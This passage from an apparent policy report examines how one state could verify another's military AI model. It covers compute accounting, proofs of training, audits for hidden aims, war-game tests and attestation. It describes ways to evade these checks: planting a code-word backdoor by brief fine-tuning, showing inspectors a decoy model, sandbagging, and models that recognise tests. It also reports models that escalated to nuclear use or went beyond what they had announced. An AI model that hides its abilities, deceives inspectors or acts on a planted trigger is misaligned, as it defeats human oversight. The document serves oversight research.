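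*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines a developer who tries to train a model of that size over such connections, with no more than 16 H100-equivalents at each site. This is the limit in the most restrictive proposal the study found, so every site would be small enough to avoid reporting requirements. To use 1,000 secret chips this way, State B would need 63 sites. Each would draw about as much power as 16 chips in an ordinary data centre, which is far too little for a satellite to detect.

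So far, developers are known to have trained only much smaller models this way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites startups that had trained models across continents with up to 10 billion parameters (weights), about a fortieth as many as Llama 3.1-405B. It warns that within a decade, inspectors could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs if the methods keep improving.

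*The Closing Window* (2026) discusses how governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored groups of chips, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers between sites. A lower threshold would bring inspectors into many more ordinary businesses, and a competent state might disguise the transfers. Tracking individual chips from the factory would still help, because it doesn't depend on how many chips are in one building. But it wouldn't help if State B could train on untracked consumer hardware.

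Better algorithms would make State A's measurement error matter more, even if its equipment worked as well as before. Suppose that training a dangerous planning model takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations today. That is almost half of what State B's declared chips can do in 90 days, so State A's accounting would reveal the training. If better algorithms cut the requirement to a tenth, State B could train the same model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is within State A's 10 percent error. Baker and colleagues accept that no limit of this kind can hold indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while states prepare defences against capabilities that will later spread.

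Compute accounting could not find a hidden planning cell either, because its 48 chips are only 0.24 percent of State B's capacity. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a few heavily guarded data centres and monitoring every copy in use there. This should work reasonably well against thieves, but State B owns the weights and could have copied them before the first inspector arrived.

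## Checking how a declared model was trained

Compute accounting depends on State B's own description of what its chips did. State B says that 12,000 chips spent 90 days training its supply-route model. If some of those chips were really training another model, the totals would still add up. To rule this out, State A needs a proof of training, which ties the finished model to the data and code that State B declared.

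Repeating the whole run would be the surest proof, but it would take 12,000 chips for another 90 days. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that checked every developer this way would have to spend as much on computing as all of them combined. Most proposals therefore have the inspector repeat a small, randomly chosen part of the run.

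### Commit first, then draw the sample

Training changes a model's weights in small steps. At each step, the code takes a batch of data and adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer errors on that batch. Every so often, it saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights. Developers already do this so that a run that crashes can restart from the last checkpoint. The checkpoints also divide the run into segments that an inspector can repeat separately.

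State B first commits to its records by giving State A cryptographic hashes of its data, its code and settings, and each checkpoint. State A can't recover the weights from a hash, but it can detect whether State B later replaces a checkpoint. State B can also hash the hashes together in pairs, and repeat this with the results until a single hash (the root of a "Merkle tree") covers everything. It can then reveal one checkpoint and show that it is covered by the root without revealing the others.

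The inspectors draw the segments they will check only after State B has made its commitment. If State B knew the choice in advance, it could train those segments honestly and invent the rest. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientific results, draws the segments using a random value generated after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. Two governments could just roll dice in the same room.

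For each segment, State B hands over the starting checkpoint and the data. The inspectors confirm that these match the hashes, repeat the training, and compare the resulting weights with the checkpoint that State B declared. Baker and colleagues, as well as Scher and Thiergart, propose doing this in a small data centre that both states trust.

The two sets of weights will rarely match exactly. Chips round their results and add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, so small differences build up. Let W₀ be the starting checkpoint, W₁ the declared end of the segment, and V the end that the inspectors reach. Choi and colleagues measure the error as

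|V − W₁| ÷ ½(|V − W₀| + |W₁ − W₀|),

where the bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. This is the gap between the two end points as a share of the average distance travelled. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and finished 0.1 apart, the error is 1 percent. The segment passes if the error is below an agreed limit. A tight limit would lead to false accusations, and a loose one would leave State B room for small changes.

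### From stolen models to rival states

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced this method in *Proof-of-Learning* for commercial use. A company could show that it, and not a thief, had trained a model, or check that outside contractors had done the training it paid for. As a guarantee against forgery, they argued that working backwards from finished weights to a plausible training history takes at least as much computing as training does.

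This should deter a thief, who wants to avoid the cost of training. It is less useful against a state, which might pay for a second run to hide the first. Researchers also found that dishonest developers could forge records that passed the checks in early schemes.

In 2023, Shavit adapted the idea to check compliance with rules on large training runs. Under his scheme, AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights, developers would keep records of how each snapshot was produced, and governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could train in secret elsewhere. The scheme needed a way to prove that the records were true, but Shavit left that problem open.

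Choi and colleagues took up a closely related problem, which they called proof-of-training-data. They wanted a test that would work even against a developer willing to spend more on a forgery than on the original run. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. Their scheme takes both choices away from the developer by fixing them with a number computed from hashes of the whole data set. If State B changed one word of its data, the order would be completely different, so it could not easily search for a starting point or an order that made a false data set fit the finished model.

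They also found a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment. A model does unusually well on data it has just seen, and the effect fades as training continues. Inspectors can therefore test each checkpoint on a 1 percent sample of the data that supposedly came just before it. Together, these checks add about 1.3 percent to the compute used in the original run.

The memorisation test works only on data that State B has declared. In an experiment with the small language model GPT-2, researchers simulated a developer who secretly added data to one of 18 training segments, and the test did not detect it. But the weights had moved suspiciously far in that segment, and re-running it revealed the addition, even when the extra data was only 5 percent and came from a different source.

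### The odds of catching a false segment

Let a training run have *N* segments, of which State B has falsified *k*, and let the inspectors re-run *m* segments drawn at random. Each false segment escapes with probability 1 − *m*/*N*. As long as *k* is small, the chance that all of them escape is about (1 − *m*/*N*)ᵏ, so the inspectors catch at least one with probability

P ≈ 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)ᵏ.

If 10 of 1,000 segments are falsified and inspectors re-run 100 at random, their chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If only one is falsified, the chance is 10 percent. To raise the chance to 95 percent, they would have to re-run about 260 segments in the first case and 950 in the second.

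They would struggle to do this. If State B's supply-route run had 1,000 segments, each would take 12,000 chips a little over two hours. A trusted data centre with 1,000 similar chips would need 108 days to repeat 100 of them, longer than the original run took.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that samples much smaller units. It makes a record after every update of the weights, not just at each checkpoint. Hashing every weight would be slow, so the system hashes a compressed summary, designed so that a hidden change must either alter many weights or show up in the summary. It then replays about 1 percent of the updates. On a model with 2 billion weights, this lengthened training by at most 19 percent.

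By the same formula, a 1 percent replay would have about a 95 percent chance of catching State B if it falsified 300 updates, but only a 22 percent chance if it falsified 25. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the system caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or swap enough data to matter. However, they spread the tampering evenly through the run, which makes it easier for random sampling to find.

The system was designed to keep machine-learning researchers honest, and it would need stronger protection against a state. The fast version relies on disguised software that runs on the developer's own machines, on the assumption that the developer cannot alter or imitate it. State A could hardly assume that State B's intelligence services would be unable to do so.

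### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

Re-running requires State B to open its data, code and weights to someone, even if only inside a trusted building. A zero-knowledge proof of training would avoid this. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to prove that a developer trained a model correctly on a committed data set without revealing anything more about the model or the data.

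To produce a proof, State B would write the training as a huge set of equations that all hold only if every step followed the declared procedure. State A would then send random challenges, which State B would almost certainly fail if its numbers broke any equation. The proof is quick to check, but producing it takes a lot of computation and memory because the equations cover every intermediate value of the calculation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total. The work fits on one chip only because the software handles the model's layers one at a time.

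The technique is only a few years old. *zkDL* (2023) claims to be the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 882 seconds per training step for Kaizen, a 2024 system that its developers tried on an image model with 10 million weights. Xia and colleagues report that a newer system can prove a step for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights in two to four minutes, which is still about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. That system covers only a light form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on.

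Baker and colleagues estimate that proving ordinary training with existing methods takes around 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. At that rate, proving one day of training would take almost 1,400 years on the same hardware.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that most of this overhead is avoidable. Their June 2026 blueprint, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, combines proofs with random sampling. During training, State B would publish hashes of intermediate results, while network taps that State A trusted would hash the traffic between machines. If State A challenged a step, State B would repeat it on its own chips and prove that a random sample of the arithmetic was correct and matched the published hashes.

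They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, not counting the proofs themselves. Most of the added cost would come from making the chips repeat their calculations exactly, which would also remove the need for a tolerance. The design of the model would stay secret too. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that zero-knowledge proofs of training normally reveal the training procedure, because the checker needs to know what the developer is supposed to have done.

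Nobody has built this system yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. For now, re-running looks like the better option. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes the same choice, with checks in an isolated data centre as its tentative plan A and zero-knowledge proofs as plan B.

### Eight seconds of computing

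State B could change its planning system without falsifying any part of a long training run. It could take the honestly trained model and fine-tune it, which means training it briefly on a small set of new examples. Suppose the model has 10¹¹ weights and the examples contain 10⁸ tokens (words or parts of words). Training takes about six operations per weight for each token: two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out the corrections. The total is

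6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

At 40 percent utilisation, State B's 20,000 chips perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the whole cluster could do this work in about eight seconds. Nobody would use the whole cluster for such a small job, but a single eight-chip server could finish it in just over five hours.

Those operations are about one millionth of what the cluster can do in 90 days, and State A's measurement error of 10 percent is 100,000 times larger. State B could therefore give the system a new disposition, such as a willingness to draft first-strike plans for users who enter a certain code word, and State A could not detect it from the compute accounts.

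It might need far fewer examples than this. Liu and Sharma cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant as models grow. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot yet detect backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) if the developer inserts them with a little extra data or a slight change to the weights.

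### Re-running the last stages

State A can protect itself by always re-running the last stages of training instead of sampling them at random. Developers usually fine-tune a model at the end, and inspectors could re-run a job as small as the one above in five hours on one server. They could then use random sampling only for the long early part of the run. A false segment there probably matters less, because later training tends to overwrite what the model learned earlier, although a behaviour that State B planted deliberately might last.

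State B should also commit to a hash of the final weights. The inspectors would check that the last segment they re-ran ended at those weights, within the tolerance. Liu and Sharma's system similarly rejects a finished model that doesn't match its training record. The inspectors' check would prevent State B from secretly adding a substantial training stage after the last declared segment. A very small alteration might still fit inside the tolerance unless the chips could repeat the training exactly.

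But a hash identifies only the model that State B presents. State B could copy that model, spend five hours fine-tuning the copy, and give it to the general staff. The declared model would still have a perfect record. To catch this, State A would have to check the weights on the working machines against the hash.

The last stages of training are short, but existing schemes cover them poorly when developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. The model therefore produces much of its training data during training. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning because their scheme fixes the order of the data in advance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave it to future work, although they note that the most advanced models increasingly depend on it.

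State B could log every attempt and score so that inspectors could repeat the updates. But inspectors would also have to check that the model made those attempts and that the scoring followed the declared rules. A scoring rule that gave extra points for speed and surprise could teach the system to favour a first strike even if no training document recommended one.

### What the training data reveals about behaviour

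If every check succeeded, State A would know exactly which data had produced the planning system. That would tell it more about the system's capabilities than about how the system would behave. Choi and colleagues mainly expect the data to help auditors decide what to test. A large collection of texts on breaking into computers, for instance, would be a reason to test the model's hacking skills. In State B's case, inspectors might look for worked examples of moving fuel to a border without being noticed.

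Much of the data would be ambiguous. A military planning system has to learn from manuals, exercises and histories of past campaigns, and many of these describe surprise attacks. An account of Pearl Harbor could help it plan such an attack or recognise one in time. The inspectors couldn't resolve the ambiguity by counting such documents, because a few samples can be enough to plant a behaviour.

State A could learn more by experiment. If a set of documents in the last stage of training looked suspicious, it could repeat that stage without them and put both versions of the model through the same simulated crises. If only the version trained on the documents drafted a first strike, the documents would probably be the cause. At five hours a run, inspectors could try this dozens of times. They could not test documents from early in training this way, because each test would mean repeating most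 of a 90-day run.

Liang and colleagues propose testing the finished model instead of checking its training history. State B would commit to the model's final weights, State A would then choose the test questions, and State B would prove how the model scored on them without revealing the weights. Because State A chooses the questions after State B commits, State B could not train the model to pass those particular questions.

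A proof for a model with 13 billion weights would take an estimated 131 seconds for a text of 512 tokens, based on measurements of the main operations. This time does not depend on how long the training took. The proof covers only the chosen property on the chosen text and does not guarantee the model's safety in general.

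## Testing how a model is disposed to act

State A can test directly what the planning system does when a general asks for an "exercise" near the border by running it through simulated crises of this kind. Even a complete record of training would not show this. Researchers have run such tests on commercial models for several years. Their results suggest that a model's behaviour in one crisis is easy to observe but is a poor predictor of its behaviour in the next.

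### What inspectors can do at each level of access

At the lowest level of access, inspectors can only type questions and read answers. That is enough to catch the planning system drafting a first strike. With finer control over the input, inspectors can also write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue. This technique, called prefilling, can draw out responses the model would otherwise avoid. State B could offer a chat window without this control, so the two states would have to agree in advance on whether inspectors can use prefilling.

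Inspectors who have the weights can record the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and train it further. Extra training is a strong test of capability. If the system plans campaigns badly, a little training on good examples may reveal that it already had the skill. But extra training is useless for testing a disposition, because training the system on a sample first-strike plan might create the tendency inspectors were looking for.

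The training data is most useful alongside State B's saved checkpoints, because inspectors can then compare the model before and after its last stage of training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Minder and colleagues (2025) in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than prompting-based methods did.

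Access to staff could save the most time. State B's engineers know what they wanted the model to do, which tests it failed and whether it responds to a code word. An honest answer could replace months of testing, but State B would choose and brief the people inspectors met. Their answers would be most useful when inspectors could check them. If an engineer said that a particular batch of training examples had taught the system to refuse unsigned orders, inspectors could find the batch and send the system an unsigned order.

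### Early war games

Most later work on models in crises refers to the war games in Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each game, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions, while another model described the consequences. The researchers ran ten games with each model in each of three scenarios and scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

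In the neutral scenario, where nobody had attacked anyone, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26 during the game. In some games with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn.

GPT-4 never used a nuclear weapon in any scenario, but GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear strikes in about 7 percent of its actions. The comparison is imperfect because a base model also gives less precise answers. But Rivera and colleagues warn that safety training seems easy to reverse. State B would have the weights it needed to do this, so if its planning system began as a commercial model, State A could learn little from good results for the commercial version.

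### Deadlines, roles and wording

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these options on a scale that the models did not see, with nuclear posturing at 175, the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000.

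OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In games without one, the median of its highest score per game was 175, it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use 17 percent of the time, and it lost every game against the other two models. With a deadline, the median was 900, it crossed the threshold in every game, and it won 75 percent of them. An inspector who watched only the first 18 turns of one game would have reported that the model was cautious, because it mostly held back. On turn 19 it chose a large nuclear campaign, which the game's rule for random accidents turned into all-out war.

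The evidence that deadlines caused the change is suggestive but not conclusive. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the other details of those scenarios. The number of games is also small.

Claude Sonnet 4, from the AI company Anthropic, escalated to about the same level with or without a deadline. Its announcements matched its actions 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict, but at middle levels, which included the first use of nuclear weapons, it went further than it had announced in 70 percent of cases. Testing its honesty only in minor disputes would have misled inspectors about how it acts in more serious ones.

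The games also offered eight kinds of concession, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. If State B's planning system also never proposed concessions, it could steer officers towards war without drafting a first strike. A test that counted only refusals would not detect this.

The role a model plays matters too. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions instead of long games, which let them test many more conditions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, for a total of 380,560 answers.

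Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers on escalation, but they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. On average, the models chose a threat or a strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. This gap may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. State A should therefore test the planning system as State B's advisor rather than as the advisor of an invented country.

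Extra pressure had a smaller effect. When the researchers also told the models that the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, the rate of nuclear choices rose by 8.3 percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek and by about 4 points for two others. The rate did not change significantly for the remaining five.

The answers also varied when only the order of the options changed. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Suppose a model makes a nuclear threat one time in five in a particular crisis. An inspector who runs the crisis once has an 80 percent chance of missing the threat, and needs 14 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

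For some models, language matters more than any of this. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with an opponent that could not retaliate. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese, with 30 runs in each language. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of language.

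A follow-up used a version in which the model's side was already winning. The model launched in 40 percent of runs with the original English prompt, 93 percent when also told to do all its analysis in English, and 37 percent when told to analyse in Japanese. An inspector might easily have added the English instruction only to make the reasoning readable.

These rates are weak evidence of what the models would do in a real crisis, because the prompt told them that their leaders expected to win and left out any mention of civilians or ethics. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about launching nuclear weapons, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Inspectors who asked State B's system directly about a launch might see it refuse every time and not learn how it responds when an officer calls the same decision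 a planning exercise.

A disposition is therefore better described by many failure rates than by one. If a model refuses 1,000 times in a row, that supports a failure rate below 0.3 percent only for the mix of conditions the inspectors tried. To reach the same confidence for every combination of nine countries, three degrees of pressure and four languages, with and without a deadline, they would need 1,000 runs for each of 216 combinations, or 216,000 in total. That is fewer than the number of answers Jensen and colleagues collected, although long war games would cost much more to run than multiple-choice questions.

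Inspectors have the resources to test the conditions they think of, but they don't know which conditions matter for State B's system, and that is the harder problem. Jensen and colleagues point out that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the models they tested. Inspectors should at least use the ministry's real instructions, its officers' language and the kinds of document the system normally receives. The best source of realistic crises would be State B's own staff exercises, but State B has good reason to keep those secret.

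### Searching for a planted aim

War games can reveal behaviour that inspectors already suspect, but State B might have given its system an aim that nobody in State A had thought of. Researchers study this problem with auditing exercises, in which one group trains a hidden aim into a model and another tries to discover it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in an early exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four human teams found that a model had learned to exploit the way people scored its answers.

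AuditBench repeats the idea on a larger scale, with an AI agent in place of the human teams. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. A government might well worry about such a preference in an AI advisor. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. After each investigation, the agent could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

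| What the investigating agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation, including control of the model's instructions | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that had the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that began many of the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

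The best tools worked without access to the model's internal workings, but they needed more control than a chat window gives and a second model to write a large variety of inputs. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary conversation, because the agent often didn't use them or used them badly.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. In the easiest group, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on average across the tools. In the hardest group, where the models had learned from examples of the behaviour and then received the stronger training against confessing, it succeeded 22.2 percent of the time, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A state that wanted to deceive inspectors would choose the training used in the hardest group.

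Real inspectors might do better or worse than these figures. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model or a team of experts might find more. But the researchers added each behaviour in a short burst of training, which may leave clearer traces than an aim that developed gradually. Every model in the benchmark had something to find, so the results do not show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model that had nothing to find.

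*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at Britain's AI Security Institute on detecting sandbagging, which means hiding a capability during tests. One team at the institute prepared five models, two of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team had to determine which models were sandbagging. In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could question the models and examine their activations. They correctly identified one of the sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three innocent models.

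In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than they would average by tossing a coin for each model.

The extra training did restore the full performance of every sandbagging model, and a single correct worked example was enough. Inspectors who want to know what State B's system can do could therefore train a copy before testing it, without having to decide whether it had been hiding anything. An improvement would not prove deceit, because the innocent models sometimes improved too. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team of investigators and ten models, counting a trial round, are too few to estimate error rates, and that models that hide their abilities for reasons of their own might be harder to restore to full performance.

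If State A wrongly accused State B of hiding a dangerous system, State B would have less reason to let inspectors back in, even if it had nothing to hide. It could also cite the mistake to deflect a later accusation that was true.

### What a model's internal workings reveal

Interpretability could in principle avoid these problems by examining how the model reaches an answer. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise properties such as deception from the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into features that people can often name. An activation oracle is a second model that describes the activations in words.

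In some cases, these tools have found what questioning missed. In the sandbagging exercise, probes correctly detected deception by one model across many tasks and were significantly more effective than reading transcripts. AuditBench included a set of models with a hidden bias against regulating AI. In one version, an investigating agent limited to ordinary conversation found the bias in only 1 of 16 investigations. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent noticed features related to AI governance, asked about policy and found the bias in 8. With an activation oracle, it found the bias in 14.

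The same exercises also give reasons to doubt the value of tools that use activations. Two tools that used only the model's inputs and outputs found that bias in 15 of 16 investigations. Tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the models had learned the behaviour. The probes in the sandbagging exercise also raised false alarms, and the investigators found the results hard to calibrate.

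The attempt to make models more honest often led them to confess to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time following these false leads. In a treaty inspection, State A might announce such a confession as proof of State B's bad faith, and State B could correctly reply that the inspectors' own tool had produced it.

Fujimoto and Benz's objection about evidence that all experts would accept matters in practice here. The institute's exercise had a referee, and the investigators could win only if their evidence was both correct and clear enough. State A and State B would first have to agree on a referee and a standard of proof, and the losing side could easily dispute a reading from a probe.

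As of 2026, interpretability seems most useful for suggesting what inspectors should ask a system. If a feature related to concealment became active whenever the planning system discussed State A's satellites, inspectors could question the system about satellites in hundreds of ways. If it then drafted a plan to hide an invasion force, the transcript would be much stronger evidence than the feature's activation, and both governments could read it without a specialist.

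### Models that recognise a test

Every test of this kind assumes that the model would behave the same way in real use. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can already recognise when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and sometimes behave differently as a result. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, describe one experimental training run in which the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. Researchers often look for evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning, so they may miss cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it.

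This could happen without anyone in State B intending it. A system trained on many obvious tests could learn to act cautiously whenever a situation resembled a test, and this could fool State B's own engineers too.

Inspectors can try to make their tests less obvious. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation, but a world of eight countries named after colours is still easy to recognise as invented. State A would do better to replay a week of the ministry's real message traffic with a few details changed. It could also run each crisis twice, once with clear signs of a test and once without. A large difference in the model's behaviour between the two runs would be a warning, though similar behaviour might only mean that the model had recognised both as tests.

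A deliberate trigger would be harder to find. Suppose State B trained its system to draft first-strike plans only after a user typed a particular five-word phrase, drawn from a list of 10,000 words. Inspectors testing a billion phrases a second would need more than 3,000 years to get through all 10²⁰ possibilities. They could test likely triggers, such as officers' names, alert levels and dates after the inspection, but State B would know to avoid those. Theorists have proved that, for some kinds of model and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a hidden trigger that no practical test would find.

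### Finding a bad disposition and ruling one out

If the planning system drafts a first strike even once, inspectors can save the input and settings, rerun the same crisis in front of State B's engineers, and measure how often the result recurs. They can do this without understanding why it happened, and even if their other tests weren't a fair sample.

Repeating an investigation also improves the chances of finding something. The AuditBench agent found one hidden bias by ordinary conversation in 1 of 16 investigations. If each new investigation had the same independent chance, 47 of them would give a 95 percent chance of finding the bias at least once. They would also produce up to 470 guesses, nearly all of them wrong, but inspectors could test every guess directly on the model. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a guess is much easier than thinking of the right one.

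But inspectors who found nothing 47 times could not tell whether the model had no hidden behaviour or had hidden behaviour that their methods could not detect. The result also would not apply to the ministry's working system if State B had shown them a decoy.

State B could make its claim easier to check by specifying the conditions under which it holds. For example, it could promise that the system drafts a first strike in fewer than 0.3 percent of runs on crises drawn from an agreed collection, with and without a deadline, under the ministry's current instructions and in its officers' own language. Inspectors could test that claim with existing methods.

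## Confirming that the inspected model is the one in use

A failure rate holds only for the copy of the model that inspectors tested. State B could show them a decoy system, a model presented in place of the one its ministry uses. The test results would then be accurate but irrelevant. State B therefore also has to show that the tested model is the one its ministry uses.

### How the two systems could differ

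State B could use another model, perhaps the declared one after a few hours of extra training. It could keep the model and change its instructions, for instance by adding a paragraph that applies only to the general staff. It could connect the model to other tools, so that a system that inspectors saw reading maps could also issue movement orders. Or it could leave the system unchanged and rely on its staff to ignore a refusal or edit a recommendation before the minister read it.

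Companies that sell online access to AI models can cheat in similar ways, because customers can't see what is running. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a provider could save money by using a smaller model, less precise weights, cheaper instructions or a stored answer to an earlier question.

The model in use can also differ from the inspected one by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some vendors' versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61 to 72 percent of the time on a rough measure of tool use. It also describes a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and made the company's model put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. State B's engineers could therefore say in good faith that the two models are the same and be wrong.

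Inspectors might question both the inspected model and the one in use, then compare the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to do this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. A classifier that recognises models by their writing style had earlier told different model families apart with about 98 percent accuracy, but in their tests the same approach did no better than guessing at distinguishing models from compressed copies of themselves. Asking a model for its name was also unreliable, since a hidden instruction could make it give a different one. Comparing answers is even less reliable if the owner substitutes another model for only some requests, or can recognise an audit.

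### Hashes and attestation

State A can check more exactly by comparing the hash of the tested weights with the hash of the weights on a machine in use. But State B's machine could report the correct hash while running a different model, so State A needs a reason to trust whatever computes the hash.

Attestation is meant to show that the inspected model is the one in use. It is a statement, signed by hardware, about which software or model the hardware is running. When the machine starts, a protected part of the chip hashes the software and signs the hash with a secret key. State A checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. In the system that *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes, the attested software contains the expected hashes of the weights and configuration, and it loads only a model that matches them.

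Attestation can also cover a model's instructions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service with a public policy that lists the approved model, supporting software and version of the instructions. Nvidia's protected mode adds modest overhead, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts at under 7 percent for a model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion.

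According to the same survey, chipmakers have achieved these low overheads partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. This may be acceptable when a cloud company guards the hardware for a customer, but here State B owns the hardware, so physical attacks are the ones State A most needs protection against.

State B could run the same check on hardware from several makers, which would let State A choose whose signature to trust. However, *Attestable Audits* (2025) notes that breaking any one of the systems could expose the confidential model. Another option is to combine attestation with short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scheme for AI audits that reserves this combination for its highest level, which is meant to detect active deception. The scheme's designers say this level is not yet feasible.

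Even perfect attestation would apply only to machines that take part. It would not reveal an unlisted server in the general staff's basement.

### Re-computing a sample of answers

State A can also check the planning system's answers. State B logs every request to the system, along with the instructions, settings and answer, and commits to the log with hashes. State A then picks some records at random, and a data centre that both states trust runs the declared model on the same inputs. If the ministry used another model or other instructions, the new answers should differ from those in the log.

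Honest answers can differ too, because of the same rounding that complicates re-running training. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of starting with 65,504, adding 0.001, subtracting 65,504 and adding 0.001 again. The correct result is 0.002, which Nvidia's A100 chip produces. Nvidia's L40S produces 0, because it loses the small numbers when it combines them with the large one. A language model performs billions of such operations, and a tiny difference can change a word, which then changes the rest of the answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model answered the same question 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and produced 80 different answers.

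Their method, DiFR, tolerates this noise. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If State B records the seed that generated the random numbers, the inspectors can reproduce them exactly, and more than 98 percent of the tokens they pick then match the logged ones. Where the tokens differ, the inspectors measure how far the logged token's total falls below that of their own pick. Rounding usually produces a small gap, whereas a different model produces larger or more frequent ones.

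In tests on three models, DiFR needed about 300 tokens, roughly a page of text, to distinguish a model from a heavily compressed copy almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With one model, the standard version of the method could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness when the inspectors' chips differed from the provider's.

The experiments did not test a model retrained to behave differently in one kind of crisis. Such a model might match the declared one on nearly every ordinary request, so sampling routine work could miss it. But if it drafted a first-strike plan that the declared model would have refused to write, almost every token would differ from the declared model's output, and re-computing that one record would be enough to detect it.

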